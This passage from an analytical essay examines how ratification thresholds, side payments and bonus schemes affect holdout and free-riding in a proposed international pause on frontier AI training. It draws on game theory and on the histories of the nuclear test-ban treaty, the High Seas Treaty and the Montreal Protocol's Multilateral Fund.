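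This arithmetic slightly understates the case for high thresholds because it keeps each legislature's chance of approval fixed. In Köke and Lange's model, a country ratifies only if it benefits enough from the joint effort, and the benefit it needs is inversely proportional to the threshold. Raising the threshold from four to five therefore lowers the required benefit by a fifth.

But 90 percent may be optimistic. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements, notes that 25 of the Arms Trade Treaty's 143 signatories, about 17 percent, have yet to ratify it. That treaty is already in force without them, so governments might try harder if a treaty needed their ratification to take effect. The Centre considers domestic politics the main constraint, though, and a legislator who cares little about a treaty is unlikely to support it just because it might otherwise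 fail.

A state that is content with the status quo has no reason to fear collapse either. The members of the Antarctic Treaty System adopted binding measures on tourism insurance in 2004, environmental liability in 2005 and passenger landings in 2009. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) reports that none of these measures has entered into force, although all the parties had agreed to adopt them. It notes that the existing rules continue when a proposal for new protection fails, so one party that is happy with those rules can block the proposal however many others favour it. The paper leaves open whether this explains the delays.

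Most treaties can take effect without every state's ratification. Kohnz cites the International Criminal Court, which needed 60 ratifications out of 139 signatories, and the whaling convention, which needed six out of 14, including five named countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is an exception, since every state on a long list must ratify it. *Flexible Integration* treats free-riding as the main drawback of letting states opt out, but it regards all-or-nothing cooperation as an extreme remedy and generally prefers minimum or mandatory participation rules.

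### What happens when people play the game

Economists have run laboratory tests of a game much like the three-stage treaty. Players first voted on how many members an agreement would need. They then decided one after another whether to join, and each could see the earlier decisions. They did not know their place in the order when they voted. The players were anonymous and no group met twice, which limited their chances of building a reputation.

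In theory, players should vote for the agreement size that makes the group best off, and an agreement of that size should then form. This worked very well when the group did best with everyone in the agreement. When the group needed only some of its players, players often deliberately blocked agreements that would have benefited their members.

A dislike of unfairness may be the reason. In a standard model of fairness, a player's satisfaction falls by a weight, α, times how far the others are ahead, averaged over all the other players. In the version of the experiment that needed three members, a player with an α above 0.584 would be more satisfied with no agreement than as one of three members while others free-ride. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who developed the model in 1999, estimated that at least 40 percent of players have an α above 0.5. Players who would block a three-member agreement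 may therefore be fairly common.

Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2013), in *Minimum participation rules for the provision of public goods*, tested whether a weaker rule makes agreement easier to reach. They compared a rule that required everyone to join, a rule that required only some, and a rule that tried for everyone first and then fell back on some. The weaker rules did not lead to more agreements, and unanimous agreements were the most effective once reached. This counts against the common assumption that a lower threshold is safer, at least among small groups of people who would all gain from cooperating.

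The voting experiment supports high thresholds as a way to reduce free-riding, but it is less informative about holdup because players knew what membership required before deciding and could only join or stay out. If the last player could have asked for money, the others might have refused to pay out of the same dislike of unfair outcomes that led players to block partial agreements.

*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that participation thresholds make real treaties easier to ratify. It starts from the problem that states often fail to cooperate because they are unsure whether others will, and describes thresholds as provision-point mechanisms, like the collector's target for the streetlight.

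Even if thresholds speed up ratification on average, some states may hold out near the end, so a better test for holdup is the pace of ratification just below the threshold. Ratifications should speed up as the threshold approaches if states mainly respond to being needed, but slow down well before it if states are waiting to be last, as in the model by Iaryczower and Oliveros.

### If states can reopen the terms

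The treaty models described above are of little help in understanding holdup because they fix each state's obligations before anyone ratifies. Kohnz leaves out side payments, and Köke and Lange give every member the same obligation. The last state therefore can't demand payment or easier terms in return for its signature. It can only accept or reject the treaty, and it accepts if the treaty benefits it.

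When the terms can change, the last of the five states to sign can again obtain its payment of 6, which leaves the other four with 2.5 each. That is still slightly better for them than a threshold of four, where the fifth state free-rides and they get 2 each. The free-rider gets 8 without pausing, whereas the last state to sign does pause.

The four should therefore prefer the higher threshold if the payment is below 8, that is, if the last state wins less than 60 percent of the surplus. A government can expect holdup and still reasonably choose a high threshold. However, the comparison leaves out delay and the chance that one state never ratifies, and it assumes the four pay in money rather than compute.

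Negotiators could try to avoid the payment with a no-reopening rule, under which states can only accept or reject the text once it is open for signature. But the rule is hard to believe, because the other four would want to break it as soon as the fifth state refused. They would get nothing by keeping the rule, but would still get 2.5 each after paying.

The need for new votes in their own legislatures might make the rule more credible, but a government can still offer a chip licence or a security guarantee in a separate agreement without changing the treaty. An effective rule would also have to cover such side deals, including secret ones.

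The treaty could instead promise every member any concession that a later signatory obtains. If giving the fifth state extra compute also meant giving it to the other four, the concession would weaken the pause far more, and the four might actually prefer no deal to granting it. Such a clause suits compute allowances because the treaty can define them for everyone. It is of little use for security guarantees, because a government is unlikely to extend them to its rivals.

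A credible no-reopening rule could also hurt the other four states. If the last state would lose 2 from the pause, the rule blocks the payment of 9 that would have brought it in, and the other four get nothing instead of 7 between them. If the last state would instead gain 4, the rule saves the others a payment of 6. The four can therefore expect to do better with the rule only if they think the chance that the last state would lose from the pause is below about 46 percent.

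They may find that chance hard to judge. Cope and Morrow conclude in *The Limits of Information Revelation in Multilateral Negotiations* that states will reveal how they would trade one issue against another, but not the minimum they need to ratify. Negotiators therefore cannot always tell whether a state needs a concession or would merely like it.

Still, closing the text helps even when information is imperfect. States that expect no second chance have to make their demands during the drafting, when none of them is yet the last to sign. Five equal states would then each keep their 4. A state with more influence over the draft could get better terms, but it would have to negotiate them while the others could make demands too.

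## The case for thresholds that no single state can block

The opposite approach is to set the threshold below what the willing states can supply together, so if one state asks too much for its signature, the others can start the pause without it.

Setting the threshold below the full number of states also protects the pause against states that fail to ratify for reasons other than holding out for a better deal. If each of twenty states independently has a 10 percent chance of never ratifying, a pause that requires all twenty has an 88 percent chance of never taking effect, compared with 13 percent for one that requires any 17.

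### How much spare weight a pause needs

The spare weight is the willing states' total weight minus the threshold. If the willing states can meet the threshold together, one of them is pivotal when its weight is greater than the spare weight.

Suppose six willing states hold 35, 20, 15, 12, 10 and 8 percent of the world's AI compute. If the pause requires states holding 75 percent to join, it can proceed without up to 25 percent, so only the state with 35 percent can block it alone. If the threshold is lowered to 65 percent, the pause can proceed without any one state. The highest threshold that gives no state a veto is the total minus the largest state's share.

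States can also refuse together. At a 75 percent threshold, the states with 20 and 10 percent of the weight could together block the pause. At 65 percent, a pair could block it only if it included the largest state. If some states are likely to bargain as a bloc, the drafters should add up their weights and treat them as one state.

The drawback of a lower threshold is that the pause may start with fewer members. At 65 percent, it could start without the state that has the most compute, which would then keep training while the others stopped. That state might prefer this outcome, since staying out left it better off than joining in the five-state example. Going ahead without a state denies it a payment but doesn't give a free-rider any reason to sign.

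### When either of two states could sign

Suppose a pause is one signature short and either of two states could supply it. The pause gives each of them a payoff of 10, whoever signs, but signing reduces the signer's payoff by 6. Neither can extract concessions for signing, because the existing signatories could turn to the other. But each would prefer the other to sign, since it would then get 10 instead of 4. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma.

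If everyone expects one particular state to sign, it will sign and the other will not. But two similar states may have no way to settle which of them should sign. Game theorists then look for a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which both sign with the same probability p and neither can gain by changing its own probability. Signing gives a state 4 for certain, and refusing gives it 10p on average. These are equal when p = 0.4, so there is a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent chance that both states refuse and the pause fails, although both wanted it.

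Adding candidates makes this worse. With m candidates who each refuse with probability q, a state that refuses gets 10 unless all the others refuse too, so

10 × (1 − q^(m−1)) = 4

This gives q^(m−1) = 0.6, and the chance that all m refuse is 0.6^(m/(m−1)).

| Candidates for the last place | Chance that each signs | Chance that all refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 23% | 46% |
| 5 | 12% | 53% |
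| 10 | 6% | 57% |

These failures can hurt the existing signatories as much as holdup would. In the five-state example, paying the last state left the four signatories with 10. If a second candidate could take the last state's place, the four would pay nothing, but they would get their full gain of 16 only 64 percent of the time, an average of 10.2. With three candidates the average falls to 8.6, which is less than the 10 they would keep by paying a single candidate the 6 it demands. Spare candidates are more useful against a tougher bargainer. A last state patient enough to win 9.1 would leave the four with only 6.9, less than they would average with either two or three candidates.

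The calculation assumes that the candidates decide once and cannot coordinate, which is too pessimistic for governments that talk to each other constantly. If two states face the same choice repeatedly, they can take turns joining, and each then averages 7 per decision, compared with 4 in the mixed equilibrium. A pause with separate thresholds for declaring compute, capping it and halting training would create several such choices, although neither state would want its turn to fall on the halt.

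Repeated talks also help, mainly by turning failure into delay. If both states refuse at one session, they can try again at the next. Suppose a deal one session later is worth 95 percent of the same deal now. A state is then indifferent between signing and waiting when

4 = 10p + (1 − p) × 0.95 × 4

This gives a p of about 3 percent, so the pause starts eventually but takes about 16 sessions on average. If a deal keeps only 90 percent of its value, the average falls to about eight sessions. A fixed final session would limit the delay, but if the talks reached that session, both states would again refuse with a probability of 36 percent.

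### Forty-four states that must all ratify

Any one of 44 states can block the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 have ratified it. They are the states, listed in Annex 2, that had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, where governments negotiated the treaty.

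Koplow (2017), in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, explains why the test-ban negotiators accepted such a demanding rule. They wanted no state to give up testing before its rivals did. Many also insisted on including the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel from the start. A simple count of ratifications could not guarantee that. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states to take effect, and at the time it looked as if it might do so without the United States or Russia, which had by far the most chemical weapons. Both ratified soon afterwards, but the test-ban negotiators wanted to avoid the same risk.

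The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty knew that requiring every listed state to ratify would give each one a veto. The United States proposed that ratification by 95 percent of the states on a list should be enough for the treaty to take effect. A core group that included China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Egypt insisted on ratification by every state of possible nuclear concern, and the Americans gave way because they feared that the alternative was no treaty. They hoped political pressure would eventually persuade every state to ratify. Most negotiators expected a delay of a few years at most.

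Of the five states that Koplow names in the core group, only the United Kingdom is a ratifier today. The other four may have demanded a long list because they wanted protection against being bound before their rivals, or because they were content with a treaty that never took effect.

The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, and its talks on the test-ban treaty ended in August 1996 without reaching it. *30 years later* (2026), published by the international physicians' anti-nuclear movement IPPNW, recounts that the UN General Assembly then adopted the treaty by a vote. This got around the veto on adopting the text, but the states listed in Annex 2 still had to ratify it themselves.

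### Who is missing and what they are waiting for

Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

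The Senate has kept the United States from ratifying the treaty. It voted 51 to 48 against in 1999, when approval required two-thirds in favour, and Koplow reports that the Obama administration later wanted to try again but never found the votes. Koplow cites some observers who expect that China, and perhaps Israel, would ratify soon after the United States did. India and Pakistan would probably need a change in their own region first. India also objected during the negotiations to being listed as a required state. Koplow finds it even harder to imagine Iran and North Korea ratifying.

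Russia made the same kind of link when it withdrew its ratification of the CTBT. The United States had not ratified the treaty, and Russia wanted to put the two countries on an equal footing, as Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What the CTBT is") explains. Koplow had already cited a Russian scholar who doubted that Russia would accept the imbalance for long. A long wait for a conditional pause to take effect can likewise delay new ratifications and lead governments that have ratified to change their minds because others have not.

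With nine states missing, none of them is pivotal in the strict sense, because any one ratification would still leave eight to go. No state can demand concessions for providing the last ratification, and each can truthfully tell its critics that its ratification would not bring the treaty into force. Koplow mentions reported conditions for Israel's ratification, but the main obstacles in this account are domestic opposition and regional rivalry. The treaty is therefore good evidence that a long list of required states can block an agreement for decades, but much weaker evidence of how much the last state can demand.

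A slightly looser rule would not have brought the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force. A 95 percent rule would have required 42 of the 44 necessary states to ratify, and no more than 36 ever have. An 80 percent rule would have brought the treaty into force after Indonesia ratified in 2012, but without the United States, China, India, Pakistan or Israel. Negotiators who wanted those countries bound from the start would probably not have considered that a success.

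By November 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it, including 35 of the 44 that must ratify before it can enter into force. Tonga's ratification that summer did not bring the treaty closer to entering into force, because Tonga is not one of the 44. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) describes the fourteenth conference on bringing the treaty into force, held in September 2025. These conferences can encourage ratification, but they cannot change Article XIV, which sets the requirement.

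The treaty's failure to enter into force has done less damage than it might have, because the large nuclear powers stopped testing anyway. The Korea Times reports more than 2,000 tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty's monitoring network is more than 90 percent complete, though nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. States therefore get much of what the treaty offers without ratifying it, which gives them less reason to ratify it soon.

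That voluntary restraint now looks less secure. In late 2025, the United States and Russia both threatened to resume nuclear testing. A year later, Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said Russia was keeping to its moratorium but would have to respond if the United States or anyone else tested (Vedomosti, *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США*, 2026). A stalled AI pause would be in a worse position from the start, because its signatories would still be training frontier models while they waited for it to take effect.

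### Koplow's repairs

The test ban treaty's amendment procedure does not work until the treaty is in force, so it cannot be used to fix Article XIV. Koplow therefore proposes a second treaty, an "Implementing Agreement" that would copy the whole test ban except for its entry-into-force rule. Each state could waive the requirement of 44 ratifications for itself and be bound at once, wait a year to see who else joined, or stay with the original rule. States could also join by signature alone if their own laws allowed it.

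Both parts of the plan have precedents. In 1994, governments used a separate agreement to change the seabed-mining rules of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, which dozens of states had ratified but was not yet in force. The waiver comes from the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Nominally, every eligible state had to join before that treaty took effect, but any state could waive the condition for itself. Within eight years the treaty was in force for about three-quarters of the states then eligible. It did not take effect for Argentina, Brazil and Chile until 1994, or for Cuba until 2002.

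A waiver stops North Korea from blocking a test ban between other countries, but it does less about rivals who are waiting for each other. Koplow suggests that the United States might refuse to be bound until Russia and China were, but proceed without North Korea. China could set the same condition about the United States, and each could then block the other even though the treaty no longer required either of them. In a pause with this kind of waiver, every government would in effect choose its own list of required states. The waiver would therefore remove only the vetoes of states that no government considers essential.

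Koplow admits that the scheme is cumbersome and would prefer that the 44 states ratify. Koplow also describes a simpler option, which is to draft the treaty so that a later conference of signatories can lower a threshold that has proved too high. In a conditional pause, this would limit what the last state needed could demand, since the others could vote to proceed without it. But governments that ratified because of the high threshold might feel cheated, so each should probably be free to reject the lower one.

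### Sixty ratifications from anyone

The 2023 High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, needed ratification by any 60 states to enter into force. It opened for signature in September 2023 and reached that threshold almost exactly two years later, as IISD's *With 60 Ratifications BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* reports. Morocco and Sierra Leone became the 60th and 61st states to ratify it, both on the same day, according to UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025).

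AIDA's *Historic milestone for global ocean protection* (2025) adds that Sri Lanka and St Vincent and the Grenadines had ratified earlier that week. The four ratifications raised the total from 57 to 61. Any three would have been enough, so none was pivotal.

It is unclear whether any of these late joiners obtained something in return, and a ratification announcement would be unlikely to mention it. But they had little bargaining power. The treaty had 145 signatures, so more than 80 other signatories could still have supplied a missing ratification. If a government had demanded money or a change to the text, the others could have waited a few weeks for another signatory to ratify.

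The volunteer's dilemma did not stop the treaty either. States do not seem to have waited in the hope that others would complete the count. The first 57 ratifications took about 20 months, or roughly two every three weeks, and then four came in a single week. More than 80 states had ratified by the time the treaty took effect in January 2026, according to IFAW's *High Seas Treaty enters into force, a historic leap for ocean protection* (2026), so at least 20 joined when their ratifications were not needed.

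This is encouraging for plain counts, but the treaty was a fairly easy case. Most governments probably give up little by ratifying it, much less than the 6 in the earlier example, and some may want the credit. If they gave up 1, the two candidates for the last place would both refuse only 1 percent of the time. A leading AI power would give up far more by halting frontier AI training.

### Counts, shares and lists compared

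| Threshold | When one state can block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count of states | No more states are willing than the rule requires | The agreement can start without the states that matter most |
| Share of a total | The state's weight exceeds the spare weight | Removing the largest state's veto may require a very low threshold |
| List of named states | The state is on the list | Even a minor state can block everyone |

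Many treaties combine these rules. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, required both a minimum number of states and a minimum share of emissions before it took effect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and any 40 other states. Each of the three named states could therefore block the treaty, but no other single state could. France and China were unlikely to join soon and were not on the list, so they did not delay the treaty by staying out until 1992.

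The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space needed ratification by only the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union to enter into force. Koplow points out that China, France, North Korea, Vietnam and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) never joined it. If it had required ratification by every state on the list in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, those five would still be keeping it out of force, despite its 125 parties.

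Requiring every state on a named list to join can work when all of them want the agreement. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe needed all 22 of its named states and was in force by July 1992. A short list of committed states may therefore be safe, but a long list that includes doubtful states is risky because any one of them could block the agreement. For an AI pause, this favours naming only the states without which the others would not want to pause, then requiring a set number of other states that is several fewer than the number eligible.

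Such a rule would take the veto away from most potential holdouts, but not from those with the most bargaining power. Extra signatories help only if they can substitute for the state that refuses. Twenty countries with small AI industries may be interchangeable, but none of them can halt training in China or the United States. If neither of those two would pause without the other, a threshold that could be met with only one of them would change nothing, because each would still refuse to ratify until the other did.

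## The case for paying reluctant states to sign

When no other state can take a holdout's place, the signatories can still pay it to join. In the five-state example, paying the last state 6 leaves the four signatories with 10, while racing would leave them with nothing. On this view, the signatories should pay the last state's price if the pause is worth far more to them than that.

Paying the last state to sign rewards it for waiting, which gives other states a reason to wait too. A good design has to compensate a state that loses from the pause without making delay profitable for others. The best-known attempt at this is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

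### How China and India joined the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, before it could take effect (UN Environment Programme, *Article 16*). The United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and most of western Europe had ratified by the end of 1988 (Dutch government treaty database, Overheid.nl, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*). The protocol took effect on schedule on 1 January 1989.

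The Montreal Protocol did not need China or India, which used only a small fraction of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals at the time. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, explains that their refusal still worried the members because the two countries had 35 percent of the world's population and fast-growing demand for refrigerators and other products that used the chemicals. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to phase them out. Even if China, India, Indonesia and Brazil all kept to that timetable, their growth was projected to double the 1986 level of CFC production.

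China and India wanted the industrialised countries to pay all their "incremental costs", the extra expense of switching to safer chemicals. The original text offered them little more than the delay and a vague promise of help. They argued that the rich countries had caused the problem. In 1987, those countries had less than a quarter of the world's population and used 88 percent of its CFCs. China proposed an international fund in 1989. India also feared depending on foreign manufacturers for the substitutes, so it pressed for the technology to make them.

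The members agreed to most of this in London in June 1990. According to UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the 60 parties already accounted for more than 90 percent of production and consumption. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, nevertheless told them there could be no meaningful protocol without incentives for newly industrialising countries.

The London amendments set up a Multilateral Fund with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which could rise by up to $80 million as more countries joined. The United States would provide a quarter of the initial sum. UNEP's *Decision II/8* committed the fund to meeting "all agreed incremental costs" of eligible developing countries. If its members could not reach consensus, a decision needed majorities of both the paying countries and the recipients. The amendments also required every party to take all practicable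 steps to transfer the best available substitutes and related technology on fair and favourable terms.

China joined in June 1991. Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, reports that the parties had raised the fund to $200 million by the end of that month. Seventeen countries had joined since the London meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. South Korea followed in February 1992, and India and Indonesia in June. The fund's total for its first three years eventually reached the full $240 million.

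The protocol also penalised countries that stayed out. From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to non-members either. Members planned to ban imports of products that contained the chemicals as well. A country outside the treaty therefore risked losing supplies and export markets.

The effect of the money is hard to separate from that of these restrictions. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* calls access to the fund a major impetus for China's ratification. Pfluger concludes that India joined for the money and technology and to avoid trade sanctions, despite serious objections at home. About twenty countries joined in 1992, more than twice as many as in 1991, which fits a rush to join before the export ban. Some developing countries needed neither the fund nor that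 deadline. Mexico and Egypt ratified in 1988, and Brazil joined three months before the London meeting.

### Did the fund pay for costs or for bargaining power?

Since the protocol was already in force, neither China nor India was pivotal. They were more like the fifth state in the version of the earlier example where four states are enough to start the pause. That state gets 8 by staying out and only 4 by joining, so it needs a payment of at least 4 to join. If it joined, the other four would each be safer by 2, or 8 in total. If the two sides split the remaining surplus of 4 equally, the others pay 6.

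When all five states must sign, the fifth state also gets 6, but the whole payment is holdup because the others can't pause without its signature. If a state can stay out while the others pause, 4 of the 6 compensates it for what it gives up by joining.

The Multilateral Fund's rules kept payments close to the cost of compliance. The fund could cover costs such as converting factories, retiring equipment early, buying patents and retraining workers. It had to choose the most cost-effective option, take savings into account and avoid paying for anything twice. According to India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money*, it declined to fund one Indian project because it would build a new production facility rather than replace an old one. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* puts the net cost of India's programme at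 about $1.6 billion, while the fund had approved only $24 million for India over four years.

Still, a state's full incremental cost can be more than it needs to be paid, because the state also benefits from the agreement. China benefited from protecting the ozone layer. A spokesman for its environmental agency said that the Chinese, as a fifth of humanity, would suffer most if the layer broke down, but that China would keep producing the chemicals because it had to modernise. The fund's rules did not account for that benefit. In the five-state example, pausing costs the fifth state 6 but gives it 2 in added safety, so paying its full incremental cost would overpay it by 2.

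The fund therefore looks mostly like compensation. The two countries had bargaining power because of the damage they could do outside the treaty, and a large AI power would have the same kind of bargaining power if a conditional pause started without it.

But compensating states for a pause could be much harder. Pfluger emphasises that substitutes for CFCs were available and affordable, and that consumers did not care which coolant their refrigerators used. No substitute would give a government what it hoped to get from frontier AI. Pfluger also cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that side payments promote cooperation only when countries' positions are asymmetric enough. Rich countries cared much more about ozone than poor ones did and could easily pay. If the United States and China each wanted to be paid to pause, it is not obvious who would pay.

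### Fixing the price before anyone signs

The treaty's drafters could avoid rewarding delay by publishing a compensation formula in advance. The treaty could pay each member a fixed sum for every unit of computing power it takes out of frontier training, or promise it a comparable benefit in technology or security. Early and late signers would get the same rate, so a state could not improve its terms by waiting.

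The formula has to use figures that states can no longer change. The London amendments let developing countries measure their cuts against their average consumption in 1995 to 1997, up to a limit per person. A country below that limit could raise its later allowance by using more of the chemicals in those years. Similarly, a pause that paid for the computing power a state held on the day it signed would encourage it to build data centres before signing. Using figures from before the talks began would avoid this.

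A published payment formula gives the signatories a good reason to refuse a state that asks for more. But as with the no-reopening rule, it is hard to believe they would stick to it, because they would rather pay the last state extra than give up the pause. The formula is therefore more useful for compensating states with real costs than for stopping holdup.

The treaty could also offer bonuses that shrink with each signature. Suppose an outside fund gives the first four signers 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the last state nothing. If the fund pays only once the pause begins, the four signers' joint gain from the pause rises from 16 to 26, and the last state's price rises from 6 to 11, so half of the bonus money goes to the last state. If the fund pays at signing instead, the price stays at 6 because the four keep their bonuses whether or not the last state signs. But the fund may then spend 10 on a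 pause that never starts.

Even then, the bonuses may not make signing early as attractive as being last. The last state gets 10 and the other four get 2.5 each, so matching the last state would take a bonus of 7.5 for each of the four, or 30 altogether, but the whole pause is worth only 20 to the five states. Smaller bonuses might still persuade states to sign early if they doubt they could be last, since another state may take the final place while they wait.

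### Giving earlier signers the same terms

The equal-treatment clause suggested earlier for compute allowances could also cover payments, so that early signers receive as much as any late signer. Suppose a group of rich states would gain 20 from a pause that four poorer states must also join, and each of the four would lose 2 by joining. Three have already signed in return for payments of 2 each, which leaves the rich states 14 to gain. If the rich states and the fourth poorer state have equal bargaining power, the rich states pay it 8, and each side ends up 6 better off.

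With the clause, paying that state one unit more means paying all four one unit more, so the Nash calculation gives each of them 3.5. The total is still 14 and the rich states still keep 6, so the clause saves them nothing in this example. It does remove the reward for being last, because the money that would have gone to one latecomer is now shared among all four.

The clause also makes the payers more willing to refuse, which is dangerous when the last state would really lose from the pause. Suppose it would lose 6. Without the clause, the payers could bring it in for anything between 6 and 14. With the clause, even a payment of 6 would cost them 24 in total, which is more than the pause is worth to them, so they would let the pause fail.

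The Multilateral Fund offers a way around this because it applied one rule to all recipients and based payments on their costs. Mexico and Egypt, which had ratified before the fund existed, could claim their incremental costs under the same rule as China and India. A late joiner with unusually high costs could therefore get more without raising payments to other countries. The rule was still expensive. By 2026, the fund had approved $4.38 billion for projects in 144 countries, according to UNEP's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026).

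(The clause does little if the signatories are the ones paying. In the five-state example, the four would be promising money to themselves.)

### Offers that depend on who else signs

In London, Britain offered the fund at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined the protocol. The $80 million held back from the fund worked the same way. Such contingent offers reduce the money payers risk on an agreement that might lack important members, and make more money available as each new member joins.

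Payers can also make a separate offer to each state that could complete the threshold. In the earlier volunteer's dilemma, either of two states could supply the last signature, and both refused with a probability of 36 percent. If the existing signatories offer 2 to each state that signs, signing is worth 6 for certain instead of 4, and refusing is worth 10p, where p is the chance that the other state signs. Each state therefore signs with a probability of 60 percent, and the chance that both refuse drops to 16 percent. The existing signatories' expected payoff, net of the payments, rises from 10.2 to about 11.

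The signatories could also withdraw their offer to one state once the other accepts, which would give each a reason to sign first. Neither arrangement helps much when only one state can supply the missing signature, because that state has no competitor.

### Paying signers if the threshold is missed

A conditional promise protects a signer from pausing alone, but a state that expects another to refuse has little reason to sign, because it gets the same result either way. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposes paying people who sign if too few others do. The organiser sets the number of signers needed, what each must pay if the contract succeeds, and what each receives if it fails.

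Suppose five neighbours must all sign to fund a flood barrier worth $100 to each of them. Each signer pays $80 if all five sign and receives a $5 bonus if they don't. (The $80 and $100 come from Tabarrok's own illustration in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017).) One neighbour's choices look like this:

| | The other four sign | At least one of the others refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | $20 | $5 |
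| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Signing is better whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. The requirement that all five sign prevents free-riding, and the bonus removes the fear that signing will be pointless. If all five reason this way, the contract succeeds and the organiser never pays the bonus.

If four signatures were enough, a neighbour who expected the other four to sign would get $100 by refusing and only $20 by signing. Tabarrok shows that in the simplest equilibria, exactly the required number still sign and the rest free-ride.

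In the five-state pause, an outside funder could promise to pay each signer 1 if any state refuses to sign. A state that signs then gets 4 if the other four sign and 1 if they don't all sign, while a state that refuses gets 0. If the terms are fixed, all five should sign.

But suppose four states have signed and the fifth is free to bargain. It will never collect the bonus, because its own signature meets the threshold. As before, it gets 4 by signing and nothing by refusing, so it can still hold out for more.

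The bonus does help the four in that negotiation. They now receive 4 between them if the talks fail, so the surplus falls from 20 to 16 and the last state's price from 6 to 4. With a bonus of 3 each, the price would be zero. However, the funder pays the bonuses only if the talks fail, so it has good reason to help buy the last signature. If it joins the talks on the four's side, their combined gain from a deal is 16 again and the price goes back to 6. The funder therefore has to commit credibly to staying out of the bargaining. For an AI pause, it is also hard to think of a funder rich enough to matter that is not one of the negotiating governments.

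A bonus can also be too generous. A bonus of 4 each would leave the signatories as well off with a failed pause as with a successful one, so they would pay nothing for the last signature.

Tabarrok and the economists Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas have tested refund bonuses in laboratory experiments, and Tabarrok says in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that they work. According to Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, offering bonuses only to early contributors worked best, producing more and earlier successes, but organisers had to pay refund bonuses about a third of the time, although in theory they should never have to. These results are encouraging for the use of bonuses with states that hesitate because others might not sign. They are much weaker evidence about a government that knows it holds the last signature and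 can reopen the terms.

The contract also works less well when the organiser doesn't know how much people value the project. In one of Tabarrok's examples, valuations are private and spread evenly, and a profit-seeking organiser facing a large group chooses terms under which the contract succeeds only half the time. The forum post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts usually can't raise much money because it is hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum. An organiser of a pause would need this information about only a few governments, but if all of them must sign, one wrong guess is enough to make the contract fail.

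### Objections to paying

Critics of side payments worry that paying one holdout creates others, as did Montreal's members. A major prospective contributor said in London that the fund should not set a precedent for other negotiations, and the amendments state that it does not prejudice future arrangements on other environmental issues. China and India got better terms by waiting, but the fund didn't lead other countries to hold out for an even better deal. More joined, probably because the same rule covered everyone and the trade restrictions penalized delay. A secret payment to a single state would have neither of these advantages.

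The recipient also has to believe that the money will come. A government that has halted training can't easily recover the lost time if its partners stop paying. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* records a speaker's complaint that a great many countries had failed to pay their contributions under the Montreal Protocol. The London amendments already allowed a developing country that could not meet its obligations for lack of money or technology to notify the other parties, who then had to decide what to do. Nobody could start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties met.

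A similar clause in a pause would reassure a reluctant state, but it could also give that state an excuse to resume training after a late payment. It would be safer for a neutral institution to hold the money from before the pause begins and release it in instalments as inspectors confirm compliance. A security guarantee can't be held this way, so the state receiving it would have to trust the guarantor to honour it.

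Finally, states have an incentive to exaggerate their price. *To fix the hole* (Down To Earth, 2000) reports that India asked for $250 million to close its CFC production, the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million, and they settled on $82 million after four years of argument. India had already joined the Montreal Protocol, so this was not the price of its signature. But the highest figure was three times the lowest, even though outsiders could inspect the industry's factories and products. In an AI pause, auditors could similarly count idle chips and estimate what they would have earned, but they would have much more trouble checking a government's claim about the military advantage or economic growth it expected from models nobody had trained yet.

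## The case for penalties and for starting without the holdout

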